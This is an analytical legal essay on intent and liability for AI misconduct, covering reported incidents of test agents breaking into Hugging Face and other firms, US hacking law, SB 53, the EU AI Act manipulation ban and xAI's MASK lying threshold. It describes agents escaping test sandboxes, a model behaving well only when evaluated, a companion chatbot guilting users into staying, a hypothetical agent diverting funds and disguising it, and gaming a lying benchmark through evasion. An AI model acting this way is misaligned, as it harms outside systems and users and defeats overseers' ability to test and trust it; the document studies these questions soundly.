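The article also cites a 2021 ruling that allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update with unintended effects on customers' cars. Again, the company meant to send the update. Neither case involved a program that broke into a computer when the program's owner did not want it to.

### The developer's own intent

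Suppose a developer tells its agents to break into practice computers it has set up. One agent gets out, breaks into a real company's computers, copies some files and corrupts others. Nobody at the developer finds out until afterwards.

The developer intended a break-in, but only into its own machines, which is lawful. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one target to another, so a man who tries to kill his rival and kills a bystander instead is guilty of murder. But he was already trying to commit murder. The developer is more like the owner of a shooting range from which a bullet escapes. If the bullet kills someone and the owner was reckless enough, he may be guilty of manslaughter, but the CFAA has no equivalent lesser offence. Four of the offences in the table require the developer to have intended or known about the unauthorised access. Damage by transmission instead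 requires it to have intended the damage.

A prosecutor could argue that the developer knew this would happen. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), thinks only the first company to have such an incident can claim ignorance. After several incidents, he thinks it is hard to argue that another would not be "at a minimum knowing".

This is stronger than it may sound, because developers run so many agents. If one run in 100,000 ends in a break-in somewhere, a company that starts a million independent runs should expect about ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. At least one break-in is then practically certain, and the *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a result as practical certainty. But knowing the rate of break-ins is different from knowing about a particular one. People who build long tunnels can be nearly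 as certain that an accident will kill a worker, and prosecutors don't normally charge them with knowingly killing him.

The statute's wording also counts against Kajunju. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, to limit it to people who clearly intended to enter. Knowledge might be enough for the fraud offence, but that offence also requires an intent to defraud.

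Courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A developer that strongly suspected its agents were attacking outsiders, and switched off its monitoring to avoid finding out, could not rely on its lack of proof. Failing to notice warnings does not count, because the ignorance has to be deliberate. The Justice Department's policy, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. A developer that first learns of a break-in from its logs a week later did not have that awareness.

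Mondaq advises companies to record why they relaxed each safeguard, who approved it and how they planned to contain the system, to defend against accusations of recklessness. Such a record could also help the prosecution, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk and a memo describing the risk would prove that awareness. A company that never considered the danger might only have been negligent. The law could therefore encourage companies to think less about what their agents might do, which would be a bad result.

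### Attributing an employee's intent

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts usually convict it based on what its people did and thought. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. Under the federal rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had told the employee not to do it. For many crimes, the *Model Penal Code* allows conviction only if the board or a senior manager took part in the offence, ordered it or recklessly tolerated it.

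Neither rule helps if no employee committed the crime. In the example, the engineers who started the test intended a lawful exercise, and the staff who failed to stop it did not know what it would lead to.

A prosecutor might try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed this against a bank that had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Suppose one engineer knew that the agents' safety filters were off, another knew that the test's isolation had a flaw, and a third had seen the agents messaging one another. Together they knew of a serious danger, which might be enough for recklessness. But none of them was trying to enter a stranger's computer, and combining their knowledge doesn't create that intention. Courts have been more cautious about combining employees' states of mind to establish intention than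 about combining their knowledge.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the summer's events, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". That seems right. If employees had broken into Hugging Face to do well at a task OpenAI had set them, the company would probably be guilty too, even if it had forbidden them to leave the test. But Ohm did not claim that the company is guilty as things stand. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, he told the senators that current law struggles with computer crimes that have no human intent behind them.

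The substitution also gives different answers for different incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Mondaq, a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. An employee given the same instructions might honestly have thought he was attacking a practice target, and so would have lacked the intent. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, so an employee in their position would have a much weaker excuse.

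### An agent or an instrument

Prosecutors would not need a guilty employee if the AI system counted as the company's legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on acting for others, does not allow this. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the *Restatement* a program is an instrument of the person using it. The firm thinks this is bad for companies because they cannot shift blame to a tool they used.

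Many civil claims do not require intent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer, without needing to find that anyone at Air Canada had intended the mistake.

Calling the system an instrument is less useful for a crime that requires intent. A man who steers a drone through a window to steal a necklace is responsible for what the drone does, and the intent is his own. If a fault sends the drone through the window, it is still his instrument, but he has not committed burglary because he did not intend the entry.

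Gervais and Nay's functional account of intent could provide the missing element. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contain a lot of planning by the agents. A court could treat that planning as intentional under hacking law and attribute it to the company, as it would with an employee's planning. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times).

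A company can already be criminally responsible for a disobedient employee, so it is not absurd to hold one responsible for a disobedient AI system. But convicting a company because of an employee's crime requires a jury to find, beyond reasonable doubt, that a person committed one. A court that dropped this requirement would create corporate crimes without any guilty person, under a statute that Congress wrote with people in mind. American courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they would probably leave a change this large to Congress.

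### What prosecutors have said and what plaintiffs have done

On 2 June 2026, before the break-ins became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. In Mondaq's view, this raises the risk for developers. But the order applies to illegal access, so it doesn't settle whether an accidental break-in is illegal.

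FBI Director Kash Patel seemed to think such cases were not a priority. He told Congress that the bureau needed to go after people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then changed and distributed. Neither description fits a developer whose own test goes wrong, because the developer had no criminal purpose and no criminal took the model. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

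Former prosecutors disagree. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime chief in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the department does have statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He expects prosecutors to consider making an example of a company if the damage is substantial. If he meant the CFAA's reckless-damage offence, he would still have to explain who intended the access. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at an October panel for congressional staff warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because of what its agent did.

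As of mid-November 2026, no developer appears to have been criminally charged over these break-ins. The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss. They need less proof than a prosecutor does, but they still have to show that someone violated the statute, including the same mental elements. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has indicated it will not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

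Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the main allegation, that OpenAI "[k]nowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them. Because the allegation covers causing access, LASST need not show that OpenAI did the hacking itself, but it must still show that OpenAI caused the access knowingly.

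LASST also cites a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The section applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. LASST argues that California's unfair competition law gives it the right to sue anyway. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

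State attorneys general have mostly avoided having to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to forbid new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). That requirement does not depend on what a model intends.

California followed in November with a suit for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".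 "Knowingly" therefore describes a decision that people at OpenAI made over months, for which there should be emails, test results and witnesses. The state doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the attack while it was happening. These are allegations, and OpenAI may well dispute both what it knew and whether its safeguards were inadequate.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to people and companies that operate or develop AI agents. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Press accounts paraphrase the bill and differ on what its mental-state terms apply to.

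According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Read literally, this requires the agent to be reckless. A prosecutor would have to show that a program consciously disregarded a risk, which brings back the problem the bill should solve. "Knowingly" might add little, because almost everyone who runs an agent knows they are running it.

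In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which attributes the recklessness to the user rather than the agent. The Taiwanese report has a third version, in which the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage.

Suppose a shopkeeper's AI agent crashes a supplier's website while reordering stock. Hawley's description covers the shopkeeper only if he ignored a serious risk, and the Taiwanese version only if he knew what the agent would do. MeriTalk's wording could cover him even if he had no reason to expect trouble, as long as the agent's behaviour could be called reckless. We can tell which version is right only from the bill's exact wording, because a paraphrase or translation could easily have moved a word.

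The part about developers is clearer. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability in July, so it plainly knew about that ability. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to determine the agents' intent.

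"Had reason to know" is a severe standard for a criminal law. Murphy says that executives could "face prison time", and under this standard someone could go to prison for something that never occurred to them. The requirement would also exclude very few companies, because every leading developer now has good reason to know that its agents can hack. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help at all, because hacking laws are meant to treat all technologies alike.

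### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

California's SB 53 addresses the lack of a human actor by treating some AI conduct as if a human had committed it. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and other unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

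Each of the four crimes has a mental element, but the statute doesn't specify what the imagined human is thinking. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. Murder requires malice, which can be an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Extortion requires using threats to get something, and assault requires at least a deliberate act.

An investigator could fill the gap in at least three ways. She could give the imagined human the intent people ordinarily have when they behave like this. She could try to find out what the system itself was trying to do, using the kinds of evidence researchers use. Or she could ignore the mental element and ask only whether the outward act was the kind the crime requires, such as taking someone's money without permission.

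Suppose a pension fund lets an AI agent pay its bills. The agent copies an account number from an out-of-date file and sends $1.2 billion to a stranger, who moves the money abroad before anyone notices. No person supervises the payment, and the loss exceeds the definition's $1 billion threshold. A clerk who made the same mistake would not be guilty of theft, because theft requires intent.

Now suppose the fund's bank requires a person to approve any payment above $30 million. The agent has the same wrong account number, but in training it learned that large payments often fail, so it sends 40 payments of exactly $30 million each. A clerk who did this would look like a thief avoiding the approval check. But the agent would have paid the right account if the file had been correct, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it did not intend to take the fund's money.

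In a third version, the agent does intend to take the money. It sends the money to an account it controls so that it can buy computing power, and changes a digit in the file to make the payment look like a clerical error.

| Is it theft? | Old account number | Forty payments | Disguised diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine a person with the ordinary intent | No | Yes | No, unless investigators see through the disguise |
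| Infer what the system was trying to do | No | No | Yes |
| Ignore the mental element | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ignoring the mental element is the easiest approach, but it doesn't fit the wording well. An accidental killing is not murder, and legislators who wanted to cover every death could have written "kills". Ignoring intent would also put any sufficiently expensive payment error by unsupervised software in the same legal category of catastrophe as a theft.

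Looking for the system's own intent has some support in the word "conduct", which the *Model Penal Code* defines to include the state of mind that accompanies an act. This argument is weak because California does not follow the code. In practice, looking for the system's own intent leaves the decision to the developer, which has the logs and can rerun the agent.

Imagining a person with the ordinary intent is probably the most workable reading for a past incident. It resembles what jurors do when they infer intent from circumstances, and an outsider can apply it with only the payment records. It gets the forty payments wrong, because it attributes a thief's motive to a habit from training, and it can also miss a system that disguises its actions well. But anyone who can read the records can at least see these errors and argue about them.

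Developers must also use the definition to assess catastrophic risks in advance, when the system's intent is even less helpful because nobody can examine the purpose of a payment that hasn't happened yet. A sensible risk assessor would ask whether the model could lose a billion dollars of other people's money without anyone stopping it. She would then nearly ignore the mental element, even if she would consider it after an actual incident.

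The same clause lists "cyberattack" without comparing the agent to a human or specifying a state of mind, and SB 53 doesn't define the word. If the agent had obtained the $1.2 billion by breaking into the bank's servers, nobody would need to decide whether it had the intent of a thief. But the word may still suggest a purpose. Suppose a faulty program requests a hospital's booking page thousands of times a second until the page stops working. The hospital's logs could look the same as after a deliberate flood of requests, but many people would call only the deliberate flood an attack.

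### New York's broader clause

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature passed in June 2025, also depended on whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, but it did not list particular crimes. It covered conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime under the state's penal law, if that crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The harm had to reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. The amended act defines a critical safety incident as California does, and appears to have adopted California's list of four crimes as part of that change.

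The difference could matter a lot when nobody meant any harm. Suppose an unsupervised agent runs a city's water plant, misreads a sensor and adds so much chlorine that 120 people die. New York has a crime of criminally negligent homicide. Under the original wording, an investigator could therefore ask whether a human operator who made the same mistake would have been grossly careless, without needing to know what the agent was trying to do.

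Under California's list, she has to call the deaths murder or assault. A human operator who misread a sensor would normally have committed neither, and the agent did not aim to hurt anyone, so the event counts only if she ignores the mental element. The original New York wording was harder to apply in one respect, because a developer would have had to search the whole penal law for a matching crime. But it included carelessness, which is the easiest kind of fault to judge without knowing a system's purposes.

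## The European ban on purposeful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that intent is required, but "the objective, or the effect" seems to make it optional. This matters to companies because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

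### Four conditions

The most detailed official reading of the article is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
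- the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, which means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

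A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes up in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. The Commission's example of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam, and its example of a manipulative one is a system that tailors persuasive messages to an individual's weaknesses. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, though bruises would normally not be significant enough. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

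"Or the effect" is part of the third condition, so it removes the need for intent only there. The second condition still requires a manipulative technique to be "purposefully" manipulative. A company could admit that its chatbot seriously harms users and still argue that the ban does not apply, because neither the company nor the chatbot was trying to manipulate anyone.

### How both phrases got in

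The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not have this problem, because it had an ordinary purpose requirement. In Ashton and Franklin's paraphrase, it prohibited systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour harmfully.

Legislators then widened the ban. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm and harm to groups. Another change added "effect", so that the ban also covered systems that changed behaviour without being meant to. A draft dated 27 April 2023, reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), already has both "purposefully" and "the effect of". Perhaps "purposefully" was meant to stop the longer list of techniques from covering every kind of influence, but the drafts contain no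 explanation.

A smaller change came after the EU's institutions reached a provisional agreement. That agreement, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 5*, covered harm that was "likely", as did the 2023 draft. The final law requires harm to be "reasonably likely", which points towards an objective standard.

### The Commission's reading of "purposefully"

The Commission applies the word "purposefully" to the technique, not to anyone's state of mind. Techniques are purposefully manipulative if they are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if neither the company nor the system intends harm.

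The ban also covers systems that learned to manipulate without anyone designing them to. According to the European Commission, this could happen because the training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because the system got better ratings when it manipulated the people rating its answers. The "objective" in the third condition can be the company's or an implicit objective of the system.

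The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate type, to which "purposefully" does not apply. A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information and has the effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices. This is much broader than the everyday concept of deception, which requires an intent to mislead.

The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Similarly, a chatbot's made-up facts may not count as deception if the company has told users about the problem, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

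Learned manipulation is hard to separate from incidental manipulation. Suppose a chatbot trained on thousands of romantic novels sometimes begs users not to leave. It learned this from its data, which suggests that the ban covers it, but it may be repeating a familiar line without any aim, which suggests that the begging is incidental. In practice, the answer would probably depend on what precautions the company took. Oddly, a technique could then become "purposeful" because the company was careless, but an authority can at least check the precautions.

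One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises when it is under evaluation, stops misbehaving, and starts again afterwards. It presumably deceives the testers, who approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. The ban might therefore cover some of the conduct that California's SB 53 describes as deceiving the developer. But significant harm would have to be reasonably likely, and the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system is on the market or in service.

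The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A company facing a large fine could reasonably argue that "purposefully" must require a purpose. It could also cite the same guidelines, in which the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high.

### A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving

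In a hypothetical case, a company trains a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner, and rewards it for every extra minute of conversation. The company doesn't specify how the chatbot should respond when a user says goodbye, but it learns to reply that it will be lonely, or that it thought tonight was special. Anna, a student who lives alone, says goodnight at eleven but often keeps chatting until two. Over a winter she stops seeing her friends and fails her exams.

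Real companion apps produce similar replies. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o play a human user who chatted with apps including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai and then said goodbye. Two independent coders sorted the apps' replies into six manipulative tactics, such as implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot emotionally or pressing the user to answer questions. Two of the researchers also reviewed the replies to decide which were manipulative.

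An outsider can run an audit like this without access to the company, and the results are good evidence that an app uses a manipulative technique. But no human was trying to leave these conversations, so the audit can't show how the replies affect people. The coders also had to judge what counts as manipulation, and a company could dispute their judgment.

#### Testing the objective

An authority could start with the company's objective. Rewarding the system for longer conversations shows that the company wanted users to stay, but most companies want that. Test results, complaints and product decisions would be better evidence. If a manager read transcripts in which the system made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and kept that behavior because it improved the figures, the company's objective was to keep users talking through guilt. The company only wanted longer conversations if nobody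 there ever read a transcript.

The authority could then examine the chatbot's own objective using Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, checking whether the chatbot still sends guilt-inducing messages when the conversation is certain to continue without them. The test may not work well here, because a chatbot that had learned to send the messages as a reflex would still send them.

Examining the training may be more informative. Suppose the chatbot answered 2% of goodbyes with guilt-inducing replies before the company trained it for longer conversations, and 30% afterwards. The company could repeat the training on a copy of the earlier version, without the reward for length. If the copy stays at 2%, the reward produced the behaviour, and it is fair to say that the technique "objectively aims" at keeping users from leaving. If the copy also reaches 30%, the chatbot probably learned the behaviour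 from the conversations it trained on. An authority would need the company's cooperation to run this experiment, because outsiders have neither the earlier version nor the training data.

#### Testing the effect

The effect is easier to measure. Suppose the company randomly gives 10,000 users the current chatbot and another 10,000 a version that just says goodnight. Ten minutes after saying goodbye, 2,300 of the first group are still talking, compared with 800 of the second. Assuming the guilt-inducing replies didn't drive anyone away, they kept about 1,500 people who would otherwise have left, or 65% of those in the first group who stayed. The experiment can't show whether Anna was one of the 1,500.

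It also can't show that the replies impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Some people may have stayed because they were curious or enjoyed the attention. Interviews would help, as would checking whether users stay after saying they need to sleep. The Commission would have authorities consider the average member of the affected group, or a particular person if the manipulation is highly personal. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence that the system is likely to produce it.

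| | What an authority has to show | Most useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's objective | Staff wanted guilt to keep users talking | Test results, complaints, product decisions | The company |
| The system's objective | Training favoured guilt because it kept users talking | Copies trained with and without the reward | The company, or an authority with its help |
| The effect | The replies lead users to stay when they would have left, by impairing their choice | A randomised comparison and interviews | The company, or researchers who recruit volunteers |

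#### Testing the harm

Whether the authority relies on the objective or the effect, it has to show significant harm. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission treats as the kind of harm the ban covers. The other is merely human-like and engaging, and the ban doesn't apply to it. The app in Anna's story could fit either example. The company would point out that she was already lonely, and the Commission accepts that a company isn't responsible for unforeseeable events in a user's private life. To answer this, an authority would want to follow both groups of users for months and compare their sleep, health and social contact.

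Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the law will prevent this kind of harm, because each conversation may look insignificant even if years of them worsen somebody's mental health. But the Act does count harm that accumulates, and the Commission says the timing of the harm doesn't matter for addiction-like behaviour. Krook's point is more convincing as a warning about evidence, since no single transcript would show what had happened to Anna.

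The case would be easier if Anna were fifteen, because Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it has an objective-or-effect test and requires significant harm, but it doesn't contain the word "purposefully" or require proof of an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, so an adult Anna would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

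### Intent in the designer's choices

An authority could also find intent in this case by looking at what the company could have foreseen, and the Act's preamble gives this approach some support. Under *Recital 29*, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors beyond the company's control, especially unforeseeable ones. This suggests that an authority may sometimes assume the intention if the cause was in the system and the company could have foreseen it.

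On this view, the company chose the guilt-inducing goodbyes when it rewarded its chatbot for each minute of conversation and did not check what the chatbot learned. Krook argues that problems with earlier chatbots have made such risks foreseeable before a launch. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions would lead to the same result. The argument is also practical, because the choice of a reward and the decision not to test leave records.

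But foreseeability is normally the test for negligence. If the company never thought about goodbyes, it did not have even oblique intent. Calling its carelessness "intent" repeats what the House of Lords did in 1960 and Parliament later reversed. The consequences are less serious here, since the company faces a fine rather than a prison sentence for murder, but it would still be more honest to call the company careless.

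The European Commission's effects test depends partly on the company's conduct. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise too hard without rest or water, and one could have a heart attack. The company never intended this, but the ban still applies because the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the company "has not taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures". The Commission also asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

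### Ordinary persuasion

A charity appeal with a photograph of a hungry child makes people feel guilty, and some give money they would otherwise have kept. If changing people's decisions were enough to count as manipulation, a ban on manipulative effects would cover charity appeals and most advertising as well as manipulative chatbots.

According to the European Commission, persuasion is done openly, gives accurate information and leaves people able to decide for themselves, whereas manipulation is usually covert and exploits their weaknesses. Consent can also matter. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and freely agree. A practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. Under Recital 29, common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful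 manipulation.

This is reasonable for typical cases, but openness doesn't distinguish the charity from the chatbot very well. Anna can read every word of the messages that keep her awake, and she knows that a program wrote them. The recital extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't resist, so somebody has to decide how much guilt a person can resist. The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, which makes the distinction depend partly on purpose again.

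The requirement of significant harm is a stronger answer, because the charity's donors usually lose only what they chose to give. The Commission would even allow a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort is temporary and their health improves.

The requirement to show significant harm leaves a lot of real manipulation outside the ban. If the guilty goodbyes made a million users lose half an hour of sleep now and then, an authority would probably struggle to meet it. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still apply. The Regulatory Review reported in 2024 that the legal scholar Mark Leiser considers the Act too vague and expects it to miss some "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure users. This weakens the objection that the ban catches too much. If an authority loses a case about a companion chatbot, it is more likely to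 be because it couldn't show significant harm than because of the meaning of "purposefully".

### Enforcement

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. Six months later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, nobody had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national authority, so Anna or her parents would not have to wait for the company to report itself, but they might have trouble finding the right authority. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission would each enforce different prohibitions or parts of them. The bill did not yet specify which parts the data protection commission would enforce.

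The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an annotated copy of the amending law's preamble, lists two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

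## Company safety frameworks and the EU code of practice

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that describe the risks they test for and the results that would stop a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's own wording can become a legal duty. xAI, which makes Grok, once required that a model's rate of lying not exceed a set maximum before release. Google DeepMind relies first on what a model could do if it tried to escape supervision.

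### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set out how the company would manage malicious use and loss of control. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the framework's misalignment condition for release as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a test of 1,500 questions, 500 of them kept secret so that researchers can notice if a developer has trained a model on the public ones. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie. One of their questions is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). With an invented source of pressure, the test would go like this:

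1. Researchers ask the model about the poverty rate three times in neutral words, and add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. If not, they record that it has no belief.
2. In a separate conversation, they tell the model that it is press officer to a politician who boasts of having ended poverty, and a journalist asks it about the rate.
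3. Another AI model reads the replies and sorts each into "above 5%", "not above 5%" or no clear answer.
4. A program compares the results. If the model believes that the rate was above 5% and tells the journalist that it wasn't, the program counts a lie.

This comparison does not use the true figure. A model that consistently estimates the rate at 4% and tells the journalist so is honest, even though its estimate is wrong.

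Refusals make a large difference to the result. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has no consistent belief | 10 | 10 |
| Avoids a clear answer under pressure | 35 | 0 |
| Contradicts its belief | 45 | 55 |
| States its belief | 10 | 35 |
| Dishonesty rate on MASK | 45% | 55% |
| Lies as a share of clear answers | 82% | 61% |

Model A meets xAI's condition and Model B does not, although Model B told the truth more than three times as often. Counting this way is arguably reasonable, since declining to answer misleads nobody. But a developer could also bring Model B below the limit by training it to evade six of the questions it now lies about, without making it tell the truth any more often.

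In the published results, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at similar rates, on 28.0% and 26.6% of the questions, but Claude answered honestly on 47.6% and Llama on only 21.6%. The model that lied least, at 13.1%, was a very small Llama model that got few of the facts right. It probably lied less because it seldom had a consistent belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues also report a version of the score that leaves out questions on which a model has no belief.

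The rate also depends on how many times researchers ask. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the questions when it had one attempt at each, and lied at least once on 63.0% when it had ten. It would therefore meet xAI's condition on the first measure and fail it on the second. The limit was lenient on the single-attempt measure, since only two of the models that Ren and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2, lied more than half the time.

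### Whether a consistent answer shows a belief

Ren and colleagues accept that people disagree about whether language models believe anything. For their test, they define a belief as an answer that stays the same across related questions when nothing pushes the model to lie. This is a reasonable start, because an answer that changes with every rephrasing can hardly be a belief.

But a model can also lie consistently. The model that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide what it assumes about its user's gender would presumably hide it in neutral conversations as well as under pressure. MASK would then record the denial as the model's belief and not count it as a lie. A task that depends on the hidden belief, such as the translation task they used, can expose it. MASK's indirect questions are a step in that direction, but a model could answer those falsely too.

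The pressure might also change what the model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, because a model that accepts the evidence has changed its belief.

Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, but their test does not check for this. They say they built intent "into the fabric of the examples" by choosing realistic situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody. That works only if the model takes the situation as real, and models often recognise tests.

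Some evidence supports this. The researchers took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked whether the reply had been true. Its answers matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases scored as a clear lie or a clear truth. So the model could usually tell which of its statements were false, although it might have learned to confess whenever someone seems suspicious. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. People who scored 150 examples by hand agreed with it 86.4% of the time, and a model close to the limit could pass or fail because of scoring errors.

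The more basic problem for a safety framework is that, in the poverty example, the model's employer wants the lie. A high score shows that the model will deceive outsiders when its instructions favour it, whereas the danger in loss of control is that a model deceives its own developer. AI Lab Watch says that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". I think that goes slightly too far if a model's readiness to say false things carries over from one setting to another, but nobody should base a release decision on that assumption alone.

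### What became of the limit

The copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong describes how xAI applied its condition to Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. In the model card, which reports the model's test results, xAI argued that the MASK results were no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The framework had no exception for programming models, and an agent that writes code on a company's servers has more opportunity to escape control than one that only chats.

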